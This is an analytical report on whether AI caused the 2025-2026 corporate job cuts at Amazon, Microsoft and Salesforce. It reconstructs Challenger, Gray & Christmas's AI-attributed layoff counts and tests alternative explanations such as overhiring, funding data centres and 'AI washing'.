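In late January 2026, Galetti announced that Amazon would cut about 16,000 more jobs. That brought the total to 30,000, or about 8.6% of its 350,000 corporate employees, which was the upper limit Reuters had reported in October. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, cites the *Seattle Times* as saying the combined cuts were the largest in Amazon's history. The previous record was the roughly 27,000 jobs it cut from late 2022 into 2023.

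Galetti presented the new round as the rest of the old one. In the memo Amazon (2026) published, she wrote that many teams had finished reorganising in October while others "did not complete that work until now". Retail Dive also treats the 16,000 as part of the downsizing that began in October. Reuters's sources had probably described the whole plan, and Amazon's first announcement covered a little under half of it. The large severance charge in the autumn also suggests that the plan went beyond the first announcement.

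Her reasons in January were again fewer layers, more ownership and less bureaucracy, but this time she didn't mention AI. She wrote of "a world that's changing faster than ever", whereas in October she had gone straight from a similar remark to AI. She also dropped the phrase about the biggest bets, though she said Amazon would keep hiring and investing in areas that were "critical to our future".

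Amazon might have left AI out because the October memo had produced so many headlines about AI, or AI may never have been essential to the case for the cuts. If all 30,000 job cuts belonged to a single plan, and Galetti could justify the second half without AI, then AI probably wasn't the main reason for the first half. Challenger, Gray & Christmas didn't count the 16,000 cuts as AI-attributed, as its AI total for January shows.

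Amazon's notices to Washington State were similar in the two rounds.

| | October 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut worldwide | About 14,000 | About 16,000 |
| Jobs cut in Washington State | 2,303 | 2,198 |
| Washington's share of the cut | 16% | 14% |
| Largest group there | Software development | Software development |

More than half of the jobs Amazon cut in Washington in January were in its core product and engineering teams, GeekWire reports. Many engineering managers, program managers and technical product staff also lost their jobs. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* also lists data engineers and directors. The cuts to engineering managers and directors fit Amazon's stated aim of removing layers better than anything reported from the October notice, although software developers were still the largest group.

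These lists reflect Amazon's choices about particular posts. In some companies, an employee whose job is cut can take the job of a less senior colleague, who then leaves instead. Amazon (2026) states in its notice to Virginia about the January cuts that it does not allow this.

The first round of cuts barely shows in Amazon's published headcount, which was 1,578,000 at the end of September 2025 and 1,576,000 at the end of December. Losing all 14,000 jobs would have reduced the total by less than 1%, and normal warehouse hiring could easily hide that. Most of the employees affected in October were probably still on the payroll in December, because 90 days from the announcement ran until 26 January.

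### Smaller cuts later in 2026

Galetti's January memo also addressed whether Amazon would now announce broad cuts every few months. "That's not our plan," she wrote, though she said every team would continue to make adjustments. Amazon has kept reducing its staff since then, but in smaller cuts.

KIRO 7 reports on a layoff notice for 121 jobs in Washington state that were due to end in October. Not all were office jobs, since 32 were at a warehouse in Sumner, south of Seattle. A new round of cuts the same month covered fewer than 1,000 white-collar jobs in the United States, India and the United Kingdom, mostly in the stores division, which oversees Amazon's main website (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*).

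Amazon has also kept recruiting. OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported in May that Amazon still had more job openings than any other company in Washington State, while Microsoft's openings had fallen by 46%. This fits Galetti's statement that Amazon was cutting in some areas and hiring in others, which gives some support to reallocation as an explanation. The evidence would be stronger if it were clear how many of the openings were for office jobs and how many of those were in AI.

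The latest round came on 1 December 2026, during the annual conference of Amazon's cloud business in Las Vegas. *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026) reports that the cuts affected fewer than 1,000 employees in those units and in Amazon Business, which sells to companies. EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) attributes that figure to Reuters and adds that GeekWire reported a few hundred. Amazon gave no total. A spokesperson said only that it was a "relatively small number of roles", according to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026).

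*Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026) reports that Amazon again denied that AI was behind the cuts. Human resources is probably one of the first departments where Jassy's June 2025 forecast would come true, since he had promised AI agents for administrative work. But Amazon was already cutting human resources jobs in 2023, so a few more losses there are weak evidence that the agents have started to replace people.

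## How many of the three companies' cuts are in the AI total

The AI total for 2025 almost certainly includes Microsoft's July cut and Amazon's October cut, and it probably includes the reduction in Salesforce's support staff. It leaves out Microsoft's May cut. Challenger, Gray & Christmas doesn't name the announcements behind the total, so these conclusions rest on its monthly tables. No table combines reasons with industries or states, so none shows how many of the technology industry's cuts the firm attributed to AI. But a cut of several thousand jobs has to fit within the same month's totals for its reason, its industry and its state, which rules out many of the reasons the firm could have assigned to it.

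### The monthly figures

More than half of the year's AI-attributed job cuts came in October. The table compares the AI count with the totals for the technology industry and for Washington State, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters.

| Month in 2025 | AI-attributed job cuts | Technology, all reasons | Washington State, all reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | 0 | 74,716 | 15,496 |
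| June | 75 | 1,498 | 1,268 |
| July | 10,300 | 13,037 | 9,760 |
| August | 0 | 12,988 | 2,090 |
| September | 7,000 | 5,639 | 8,936 |
| October | 31,039 | 33,281 | 40,108 |
| November | 6,280 | 12,377 | 911 |
| December | 142 | 909 | 374 |
| Total | 54,836 | 154,445 | 78,943 |

The firm published almost all of these figures, and CME Group (2025) gives the AI count for July. The AI and Washington figures for January to May and the Washington figure for July are each the difference between two published running totals.

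CBS News, using the firm's data, reported that 51,000 of the job cuts in the AI total were in the technology industry. That leaves only about 4,000 AI-attributed cuts for all other industries over the whole year.

### Microsoft: July but not May

Microsoft's May cut of about 6,000 jobs is not in the AI total. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Summer Lull in June* (2025) lists 75 AI-attributed cuts for June and the same number for the year so far, so it counts none from January to May. The 75 are also too few to include the 300 or more people Microsoft laid off in June.

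The zero is little help in explaining why Microsoft cut the jobs, because the firm that compiles the count hardly used the AI heading before July. The AI count also leaves out the cuts that CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, announced in May, even though CrowdStrike cited AI.

Microsoft's May cut could instead be under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2025 Job Cuts Up 47% Over Same Month Last Year* (2025) lists 20,000 cuts under that heading for the year so far, and the number hardly grew afterwards. The commentary in the firm's June report describes the 75 AI cuts as part of the 20,000, but its table of reasons only adds up to the published total if the two are separate. Counting Microsoft's cut under this heading would therefore not add it to the AI total.

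The 20,000 probably came from another company. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *April 2025 Job Cuts Plunge* (2025) gives 67,627 restructuring cuts for the first four months of the year, but a month later the running total had fallen to 62,015. A running total can fall only if earlier cuts are removed, so the firm must have moved at least 5,612 cuts to other reasons, most likely to "Technological Update". UPS had announced exactly 20,000 cuts in April. If those were the cuts the firm moved, they account for the whole 20,000, and none of Microsoft's are included. The 20,000 could also combine several smaller announcements, including Microsoft's, but such a round number looks more like a single large one.

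In July, however, Microsoft announced about 9,000 cuts, and Recruit Holdings, the Japanese owner of the job sites Indeed and Glassdoor, announced about 1,300 at those two companies. The two figures add up to 10,300, the same as the AI count for July.

The industry figures also suggest that the firm counted Microsoft's 9,000 cuts under AI, although Microsoft hadn't cited AI as a reason and the exact match between round numbers could be a coincidence. Technology companies announced 13,037 cuts in July. If the firm had put Microsoft's 9,000 under a different reason, only 4,037 technology cuts could have been attributed to AI. At least 6,263 of the month's AI-attributed cuts would then have to come from other industries, which is more AI-attributed cuts than those industries had in the whole year.

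This reasoning assumes that the firm recorded Microsoft's cut in July, as about 9,000 jobs, under a single reason. The state figures support the timing and the size. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Summer Lull Ends* (2025) reports 26,524 cuts in Washington for the year to July, 9,760 more than a month earlier. But the state total is weaker evidence than the industry total, because Washington had nearly as many cuts in September, when neither Microsoft nor Amazon announced a large layoff.

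### Salesforce: probably in September

Marc Benioff's podcast interview about Salesforce's support staff came out on 29 August. Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded no AI-attributed cuts that month (*Pharma and Finance Lead as August Job Cuts Rise 39% to 85,979*, 2025), so if it counted the 4,000 Salesforce jobs under AI, it most likely did so in September.

Salesforce's cuts would fit within the September totals. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% from August* (2025) lists 7,000 cuts attributed to AI, 5,639 cuts by technology companies and 9,287 cuts in California, where Salesforce has its headquarters. The firm mentions the 7,000 in its commentary on technology companies, but at least 1,361 of them must have been in other industries, because technology companies announced only 5,639 cuts for all reasons.

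If the firm counted Salesforce's 4,000 cuts in September, it must have attributed them to AI. Otherwise, at most 1,639 technology cuts could have been attributed to AI that month, and other industries would need at least 5,361, which again exceeds their AI-attributed total for the year.

It is less certain that Challenger counted Salesforce's cuts at all. Benioff was describing a reduction that had already happened, and Salesforce said much of it came without layoffs, so a count of layoff announcements could reasonably leave it out. But CME Group notes that the Challenger report doesn't distinguish between layoffs and attrition, so the report could still have included the cuts. Salesforce's denial of the layoffs came too late to affect the 2025 count.

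Salesforce's cut is probably in the total, though the case is weaker than for Microsoft's July cut. If the firm left Salesforce out, other technology companies must have announced roughly 3,000 AI-attributed cuts in September. That is possible, but Salesforce is the obvious candidate because its chief executive had publicly given AI as the reason for cutting 4,000 jobs.

### Amazon: 14,000 or 30,000 in October

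Amazon's cut matters most for the final share, because October had the largest AI count and the size of Amazon's entry isn't clear. In its 6 November report, the firm could have used either the 14,000 job cuts Amazon had announced or the 30,000 Reuters had reported the day before the announcement.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surpass 1 Million; Highest October Total Since 2003* (2025) doesn't show how many of the three companies' cuts are in the AI total. It mentions Amazon only in a table of seasonal hiring, which lists the company's plans for 250,000 temporary workers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) writes that the October data include layoffs at UPS, Amazon and Target, but doesn't say how many Amazon jobs Challenger counted or which reason it listed them under.

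The hiring table helps to show whether the firm classed Amazon under technology, retail or warehousing. The firm recorded 250,466 hiring plans in technology in October and only 16,005 in retail, so it must have counted Amazon's seasonal hiring under technology. It presumably counted Amazon's layoffs there too.

Amazon's cut must therefore be in the AI total, whether the firm counted it as 14,000 jobs or 30,000. If the firm had put 14,000 Amazon jobs under cost-cutting or restructuring, the other technology cuts would come to 19,281, so at least 11,758 of October's 31,039 AI-attributed cuts would have to come from other industries. That is nearly three times as many AI-attributed cuts as those industries had all year. If the firm had put 30,000 Amazon jobs under another reason, even more would have to come from other industries.

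What each size would leave for other employers in October is easy to compare:

| Left for other employers in October | If Amazon counts as 14,000 | If Amazon counts as 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-attributed cuts | 17,039 | 1,039 |
| Technology cuts | 19,281 | 3,281 |
| Washington State cuts | 26,108 | 10,108 |

If Amazon's cuts were counted as 14,000, other technology companies would have announced more cuts in October than the whole industry did in any other month of 2025 except April, and at least about 13,000 of those cuts would have to be attributed to AI. It is hard to see which companies these could be. Entrepreneur's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to the Worst October Layoffs in 22 Years* assumes 14,000 cuts at Amazon, but the only other technology layoff it describes is Meta's, of just over 600 jobs.

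If Amazon accounts for 30,000 of the technology cuts, 3,281 remain, an ordinary number for a quiet month. Washington's other 10,108 cuts still look high, but some of that excess has nothing to do with Amazon. The state's total of 40,108 was greater than the whole technology industry's 33,281, so at least 6,827 of its cuts must have been in other industries.

The larger figure for Amazon, 30,000, also fits the technology industry's total for the year. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *November Cuts Fall from October; Up 24% from November 2024* (2025) gives 6,280 AI-attributed cuts for November, which suggests the firm counted HP's plan for 4,000 to 6,000 cuts as 6,000. Adding 9,000 for Microsoft, 1,300 for Indeed and Glassdoor, 4,000 for Salesforce and 30,000 for Amazon gives 50,300, very close to the 51,000 that CBS News reported. With Amazon at 14,000, the sum is 34,300, and other technology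 companies would have to account for nearly 17,000 more.

There are two good reasons to doubt the larger figure. The firm had more than a week after Amazon's announcement to replace the Reuters number with the official one. It also counted Amazon's next 16,000 cuts as new in January 2026. If it had already counted 30,000 in October, it would have counted those jobs twice.

The firm seems to have made a similar mistake with UPS, though. CME Group (2025) reports 22,050 warehousing cuts for April, when UPS announced 20,000. In late October, according to Entrepreneur, UPS gave a total of 48,000 cuts for the year, which would include the earlier 20,000 and leave about 28,000 new ones. Yet the October total for Georgia, where UPS has its headquarters, was 46,710, up from 975 in September. The firm therefore probably entered most of the 48,000 in October without subtracting the cuts it had counted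 in April.

30,000 is the more likely figure. It would mean that the AI total for 2025 includes 16,000 jobs that Amazon hadn't yet announced. Without them, the total would be 38,836.

### The January 2026 cut under another reason

Amazon's second round of 16,000 cuts can't be in the AI count. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026) attributes 7,624 cuts to AI, less than half of that number. Those cuts were 7% of the month's total of 108,435. Including Amazon's would have raised the AI share to about 22%.

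The firm most likely counted Amazon's 16,000 cuts under restructuring. Only three reasons had totals large enough to include them: contract loss (30,784), market and economic conditions (28,392) and restructuring (20,044). UPS accounted for most of the cuts attributed to contract loss, according to KRDO's *Last month was the worst January for job cut announcements since 2009* (2026). Of the other two reasons, restructuring is closer to the firm's description of Amazon, which "restructures its layers of management".

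The firm therefore seems to have treated two rounds of the same reorganisation differently, perhaps because Beth Galetti discussed AI in her October memo but not in her January one.

But a week before the firm published its October figures, Andy Jassy told investors that AI wasn't driving Amazon's first round of cuts. The firm either missed his statement or gave more weight to the memo and the news coverage.

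This decision has a large effect on the annual figure. If the firm had treated the October cut as it treated the January one, the AI total for 2025 would have been 40,836 if it had included 14,000 Amazon cuts, or 24,836 if it had included 30,000. The January report still gives the 2025 total as 54,836.

### The three companies' share of the total

The evidence for each cut is as follows.

| Cut | Jobs | In the AI total for 2025? | Published or inferred |
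|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, May 2025 | About 6,000 | No | Follows directly from the published AI counts |
| Microsoft, July 2025 | About 9,000 | Almost certainly | Inferred from the AI, technology and state totals |
| Salesforce support, 2025 | About 4,000 | Probably | Inferred from the AI and technology totals |
| Amazon, October 2025 | 14,000, or 30,000 as reported by Reuters | Almost certainly, and probably as 30,000 | Inferred from the AI, technology and hiring totals |
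| Amazon, January 2026 | About 16,000 | No | Published, and in the following year's count |

If the AI total includes 14,000 Amazon jobs, the three companies account for 27,000 of its 54,836 jobs, or 49%. If it includes 30,000, they account for 43,000, or 78%. Without Salesforce, the shares would be 42% and 71%.

The press sum of about 33,000 jobs, or 60%, lies between the two main estimates. But it counts too many Microsoft jobs. It includes all of the roughly 15,000 that Microsoft cut from May to July, although the firm that compiled the AI total can have attributed only the July cut to AI. If that firm counted Amazon at 30,000, the press sum also leaves out 16,000 jobs that are in the total, which partly offsets the Microsoft error.

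If the share were 78%, most of the national figure would come from three companies, two of which had not given AI as the main reason for their cuts. That would leave 11,836 jobs for every other employer in the country, and HP, Indeed and Glassdoor would probably account for more than half of those.

### Worldwide cuts in a US count

Even if these shares are right, we can't treat them as shares of jobs lost in the United States, because the firm counts cuts announced by "U.S.-based employers" and seems to use a company's worldwide number when the announcement gives no breakdown by country. News reports often call these cuts "US job cuts".

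The firm records a cut at the company's headquarters unless the announcement specifies another location. It recorded 19,526 cuts in Washington in January 2026, so it must have placed most or all of Amazon's 16,000 there. Amazon's layoff notice to the state covered only 2,198 jobs. The rest were in other states or countries, but the US total includes them.

Microsoft's July cut was probably similar. The state total is large enough to include all 9,000 jobs, but the company's July notice to Washington State covered 830. In mid-2025, 125,000 of Microsoft's 228,000 employees, or 55%, worked in the United States. If the cut fell evenly across countries, about 4,900 of the 9,000 jobs were in the United States. The actual number could be well above or below that, because Microsoft didn't publish a breakdown by country.

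Amazon and Salesforce haven't published a US figure for their cuts either, so there is no reliable way to convert the 27,000 or 43,000 into American jobs. The national AI total has the same problem because it probably includes HP's planned worldwide cuts, counted at the upper end of the company's range.

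## Other explanations for the cuts, tested across the three companies

Critics who doubt that AI caused these cuts usually say instead that the companies hired too many people during the pandemic, needed money for data centres, or talked about AI to please investors, which is known as AI washing. Overhiring explains part of Amazon's cut but little of Microsoft's. Paying for data centres is a plausible motive at both companies, although the savings are small compared with the spending. AI washing partly fits Salesforce, but it doesn't fit Amazon or Microsoft, because neither told investors that AI had made its employees unnecessary.

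### Hiring too many people during the pandemic

Fabian Stephany, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, told CNBC that many companies had "significantly overhired" and that the layoffs were a form of "market clearance", Communicate reports. TV360 Nigeria's *AI Automation Accounts for Over 50,000 U.S. Layoffs in 2025* quotes him as saying that companies were dismissing people "for whom there had not been a sustainable long-term perspective". He thought they were blaming AI for their own misjudgements from two or three years earlier.

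If he is right, staff numbers should have grown faster than the business during the pandemic, and the companies should have shrunk after the cuts. The figures below come from the companies' annual filings.

| Employees | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 | Change, 2019 to 2022 | Change, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 144,000 | 221,000 | 228,000 | +53% | +3% |
| Amazon | 798,000 | 1,541,000 | 1,576,000 | +93% | +2% |
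| Salesforce | 49,000 | 79,000 | 76,000 | +62% | −4% |

Microsoft counts its staff in June and Amazon in December. The Salesforce figures are for January 2020, January 2023 and January 2025, so the last figure predates most of the reduction in customer support staff.

Headcount at all three companies grew very fast until 2022 and then almost stopped growing, as one would expect from Stephany's argument. But over the years to 2022, sales also rose 58% at Microsoft and 83% at both Amazon and Salesforce, so only Amazon added staff faster than sales. After 2022, sales rose by roughly another 40% at Microsoft and Amazon and 21% at Salesforce, while headcount hardly changed. Inflation accounts for some of the sales growth, but any surplus of staff in 2022 should have been much smaller by 2025.

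Overhiring explains the cuts least well at Microsoft. The company had already cut 10,000 jobs in early 2023, and in the year after July 2025 its headcount fell by far less than the number it laid off, because it kept hiring. A company with too many people overall wouldn't replace the ones it dismisses, though it might if it had too many in some jobs and too few in others, which is closer to reallocation. Xbox may be an exception, because some of the later cuts in games probably followed from Microsoft's 2023 purchase of Activision Blizzard, a games company with more than 10,000 employees.

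Overhiring explains the cuts at Amazon better. The people who spoke to Reuters gave it as a reason, and Andy Jassy made much the same point when he complained about the extra people and layers left by years of fast growth. In *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (Zillman, 2026), Glassdoor researcher Chris Martin says that layoffs at healthy companies may be "a little bit of a hangover effect" from the competition for staff a few years ago. The headcount table can't confirm that Amazon overhired in its offices, because most of its employees work in warehouses and delivery. Amazon had also already cut about 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, so if overhiring is the whole explanation, those cuts must have left an even larger surplus in place.

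Salesforce doesn't publish how many support staff it had in earlier years. But the low number of conversations per employee could mean that it had more than it needed. If so, it could have left some posts empty without AI.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, says that every large company is overstaffed by at least 25%, and many by 50% or 75%, and that AI is now their "silver bullet excuse", according to Fortune (2026). If Microsoft were overstaffed by 25%, about 182,000 people could do the work of its 228,000, and it could have dismissed some 46,000 without replacing them. Yet it went on recruiting. Andreessen's percentages also range so widely that almost any layoff would fit one of them.

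### Tariffs and a weak economy

Employers blamed AI for more than 54,000 job cuts in 2025 but tariffs for fewer than 8,000, a gap economists find hard to believe, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, an economic policy research centre, argues in Fortune (2026) that blaming AI spares chief executives from telling investors that they have struggled with tariffs, falling immigration and other policy changes.

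That may be true of many employers, but these three weren't struggling in that way. Microsoft's revenue had just grown by 18% when it made the July cut. Amazon is more exposed to tariffs because it sells a lot of imported goods. Yet its annual filing, *Form 10-K* (2026), shows sales rising 12% in 2025 and operating income rising from $69 billion to about $80 billion. Salesforce was growing more slowly than the other two, and its share price had fallen, so it had more reason to save money. But it sells software, so tariffs could have hurt it only indirectly, through its customers.

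### Paying for AI infrastructure

Most analysts believe Amazon is cutting jobs to free up money for AI investments such as data centres, according to Oman Observer. If so, the savings should be significant compared with that spending.

Amazon spent $77.7 billion in cash on buildings, equipment and other capital goods in 2024 and $128.3 billion in 2025, and it plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026. It doesn't publish what an average corporate employee costs. Suppose the figure is $250,000 a year, including salary, shares and benefits. Then:

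- 14,000 jobs × $250,000 = $3.5 billion a year, or 1.75% of $200 billion.
- 30,000 jobs × $250,000 = $7.5 billion a year, or 3.75% of $200 billion.

The October cut would cover only a small share of the planned spending even if the assumed cost per job were far too high or too low. At $150,000 per job, it would save 1.05% of that spending, and at $400,000 it would save 2.8%. To pay for all the planned spending at $250,000 per job, Amazon would have to cut 800,000 corporate jobs, more than twice as many as it has.

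The severance charges averaged about $84,000 for each of the 30,000 jobs, or about four months' pay at the assumed $250,000 a year. That is a believable amount for office staff, some of them senior, so it roughly supports the assumption.

The share is so small that Amazon probably didn't need the savings on salaries to build its data centres. It also had $123.0 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025, and it raised $25.0 billion in new debt during the year.

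But the total cost of the data centres may be the wrong comparison. Amazon's operations brought in $139.5 billion in cash in 2025, and after capital spending only $11.2 billion of that was left, compared with $38.2 billion the year before. A saving of $3.5 billion is nearly a third of what was left, and $7.5 billion is two thirds. (The cash saving would be somewhat smaller, because Amazon pays its employees partly in shares.)

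A company might also cut its payroll to protect its profit margin. It deducts the cost of a data centre from its profit gradually, over the years in which it expects to use the building and equipment. Amazon plans to spend about $72 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. If it spread that increase over six years, for example, the extra cost would be about $12 billion a year. Savings from the October cut would offset 29% of that, and savings from the two rounds together would offset 63%. The real figures depend on how long the equipment lasts, and some of the money is going to warehouses and satellites.

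Amazon's spending on technology and infrastructure rose by $20 billion in 2025, from 13.9% of sales to 15.1%. Executives who want to protect profits will look for other costs to reduce, and office jobs are easier to cut than what the company pays for goods or shipping. A saving of $3.5 billion would add about 4% to Amazon's operating income, which investors would notice.

The money was therefore large enough to be a motive, but that doesn't prove it was one. Jassy denied that the October cut was "really financially driven". At Microsoft, Brad Smith did acknowledge that capital spending had put pressure on other costs. Microsoft's cash capital spending was $64.6 billion in the year to June 2025, according to its annual filing. On the same assumption about pay, 15,000 jobs would cost $3.75 billion a year, or 5.8% of that spending. But Microsoft's headcount fell by only about 5,000 in the following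 year, which would save about $1.25 billion. The company probably benefited more from being able to fill different jobs than from a lower wage bill.

Salesforce doesn't fit this explanation. Its capital spending was only about $0.7 billion in the year to January 2025, so it had no comparable building programme to pay for. It could still use its savings from support to pay for other things, such as people to sell Agentforce.

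The software maker Atlassian was open about this motive in March 2026, when it said that cutting 1,600 jobs would "self-fund further investment in AI", according to The Irish Times. Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, and his colleagues analysed hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Ma writes that companies announced AI-related job cuts more often as they announced AI investments more often, and that some laid people off before investing, to free up capital.

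Ma thinks the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the correlation alone is fairly weak evidence, because companies began to talk more about AI in every context during those years. The companies that cut jobs before paying for AI are better evidence, since AI could hardly have been doing their employees' work yet.

### Pleasing investors

A company that has spent heavily on AI has to show investors a return, and cutting payroll is a quick way to do it. Saying that AI made the cuts possible also makes them look like progress rather than trouble. The consultancy Oxford Economics suspects that some firms are trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" (quoted in Fortune). It concluded in a January 2026 briefing that companies didn't appear to be replacing workers with AI "on a significant scale" (described in Lichtenberg, 2026).

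Carl-Benedikt Frey, an economist at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the *Financial Times* that he hadn't seen "any compelling evidence" that the companies announcing these cuts were automating a lot of work. He believes they announced many of the cuts to "impress" investors.

Investors don't seem to consistently reward job cuts attributed to AI. The *Financial Times* found that fewer than half of the AI-related job cuts announced in the previous year were followed by a rise in the share price the next day. Over the next 30 trading days, the companies' shares did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq, a stock index dominated by technology companies. Ma also found an average market reaction close to zero. Executives may still expect a reward, especially after seeing the shares of the payments company Block jump when it cut 4,000 jobs. Many of the companies that cite AI are software makers whose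 shares were already falling because investors feared competition from AI, so citing AI may not have caused their shares to do worse.

The market research firm Forrester wrote in January 2026 that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs have no "mature, vetted" AI applications ready to fill the roles, according to Oman Observer. Zillman reports that Forrester also counts cuts made too early, in the hope of savings from AI, as AI washing. That blurs the difference between a mistake and deception. A manager who cuts jobs because she wrongly believes that AI will soon do the work hasn't misled anyone about her reasons.

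AI washing can explain a cut only if the company attributes the cut to AI, preferably in front of investors. Microsoft didn't mention AI when it announced its cuts in May and July. O'Brien (2025) wrote that summer, in *Laying off workers because of AI is more of a fashionable excuse*, that the typical layoff notice from a technology chief executive might make readers think AI had cost workers their jobs, but Microsoft's notices don't fit that description. Amazon mentioned AI in its October memo, but Jassy then played it down to investors, the audience AI washing is supposed to please.

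The charge of AI washing fits Salesforce much better. Marc Benioff credited AI with the smaller support team, and he had a product to sell and an impatient investor to satisfy. But Salesforce also had an AI agent that had been answering customers for ten months, and Forrester says a working system like this is usually missing. At most, the charge can show that Benioff overstated how many of the 4,000 job cuts were due to AI.

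### What Amazon told New York

In March 2025, New York State added a question to its layoff notice form asking employers whether automation contributed to the layoffs, following a plan Governor Kathy Hochul had announced in January. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) explains that employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and then have to name the technology.

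No employer ticked the box in roughly the first eleven months, when New York received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. If these employers had blamed AI as often as employers did in the Challenger report for 2025, they would have cited it for about 1,300 of those workers. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, also reports that no employer cited AI in the year after the change.

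Amazon was one of the employers that left the automation box empty, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). Its notices covered 660 people in Manhattan, whom CoStar News (2025) counts as part of the 14,000 cut in October. These 660 cuts therefore probably count as AI-related in the Challenger report but as unrelated to automation in New York's records.

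Amazon's answer is consistent with what Jassy told investors two weeks earlier, but it isn't strong evidence about AI's role in the cuts. *National Law Review* points out that the state never amended the law behind the form, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. The form also doesn't define automation or make clear whether it must be the only reason for the cuts. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the checkbox will mean little without clear guidance.

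An employer that cut jobs to pay for data centres could answer carefully and still leave the box empty, because no technology had taken over the work. Amazon's answer is therefore evidence against AI having replaced the workers, but it doesn't show whether the company cut jobs to fund data centres.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs gives another reason to distrust the New York figures. In 2025 it told employees to expect job cuts as it worked to "fully benefit from the promise of AI", according to CPA Practice Advisor, yet it also left the box empty. Its New York notices may have covered other layoffs, but since it spoke so openly to its staff, it might have been expected to tick the box at least once.

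Newer laws may provide better information, though none of them covers the 2025 cuts. Connecticut's disclosure rules took effect in October 2026. California, where Salesforce has its headquarters, will require employers to give notice when AI causes a mass layoff. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* dates the signing to 30 September 2026, and Giella reports that the law takes effect in July 2027, with quarterly summaries from the state. In New York, legislators and unions urged Hochul in August to sign a bill that would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

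### Whether companies understate AI's role

The empty boxes could also mean that companies are hiding AI's role in the cuts. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned before the form changed that employers might be reluctant to admit that the technology had eliminated jobs. Such an admission could anger employees and customers and draw attention from politicians who want to regulate AI.

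In early 2024, UPS chief executive Carol Tomé said that new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. For example, she said, salespeople could now prepare proposals without asking pricing experts. A spokesperson later said that AI wasn't replacing workers. Fortune called this an "AI two-step", in which companies show investors that AI lets them do more with less while avoiding a direct link to job losses.

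Salesforce followed the same pattern in 2025 and 2026, when its spokespeople retreated from what Benioff had said. Microsoft did so to a lesser extent. Its head of sales told employees about large savings from AI in call centres in the same month that Smith publicly played down AI's role. If either company was adjusting its account to its audience, its public denials probably understate AI's role in the cuts.

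The pattern fits Amazon less well. A company hiding AI's role from the public would still want to advertise it to investors, but Jassy denied it to them in October. He had also forecast in June that AI would shrink the corporate workforce, which had already exposed Amazon to most of the backlash that the denial might have been meant to avoid.

### Comparing the reasons with the work AI could do

Checking whether AI could do the work of the people who left is more reliable than weighing a company's statements. A November 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that AI could already perform work equal to 11.7% of the US labour market, according to TV360 Nigeria. The estimate measures what AI could do if employers used it fully, so it can show that replacement is possible in a particular job but not that it happened.

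Most of the research from 2026 compares whole occupations or industries. The Yale Budget Lab found that layoffs had been rising since December 2025 in the information sector, which includes technology and media, but it couldn't link them directly to AI. It found little difference in wages, hiring or employment growth between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs. Oxford Economics argued that productivity would be growing faster if AI were taking over many jobs. The Irish Times reports both, along with a study in which the companies using AI most intensively employed 10% more workers than before they adopted it.

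These results are good evidence against large-scale replacement of workers by AI across the economy, but they are much less useful for judging three companies. The 54,836 job cuts attributed to AI in 2025 equal about 0.03% of American jobs, so national productivity figures would hardly have moved even if AI had replaced every one of those workers.

Surveys of executives are slightly more direct evidence, because executives make the decisions about job cuts. About 90% of them believed that AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies, according to an Atlanta Federal Reserve study that Ma cites. In a working paper from February 2026, executives in the United States and Europe expected AI to reduce their headcount by only 0.7% over three years. The same percentage of Amazon's 350,000 corporate employees would be about 2,450 jobs. Technology companies may well expect larger reductions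 than the average employer, but Amazon cut 30,000 corporate jobs in three months.

AI may be having more effect on hiring than on layoffs. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, thinks AI is behind much of the decline in hiring, because people can do "a little bit more with less", but she doesn't find the big layoff announcements credible. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has found dramatic falls in hiring for entry-level jobs that are exposed to AI. This fits Salesforce's account that it left support posts empty when people resigned. Microsoft and Amazon could also be hiring less because of AI, and their layoff notices wouldn't show it.

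Human Resources Director suggests that a company's plan looks a lot like ordinary cost cutting if it doesn't specify the work that AI is changing. Salesforce passes this test because it can point to the questions its AI agent answers on the help site. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, believes that customer service jobs are already being hit, and gives Salesforce as an example.

AI could help with the work of the engineers, product managers and recruiters whom Microsoft and Amazon laid off in Washington, but neither company identified an AI system that had taken over those jobs.

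### The four cuts compared

The last column shows which sense of "because of AI" the evidence best supports for each cut. It doesn't mean AI was the main cause. At Amazon in particular, the wish to undo earlier hiring and remove layers probably mattered at least as much.

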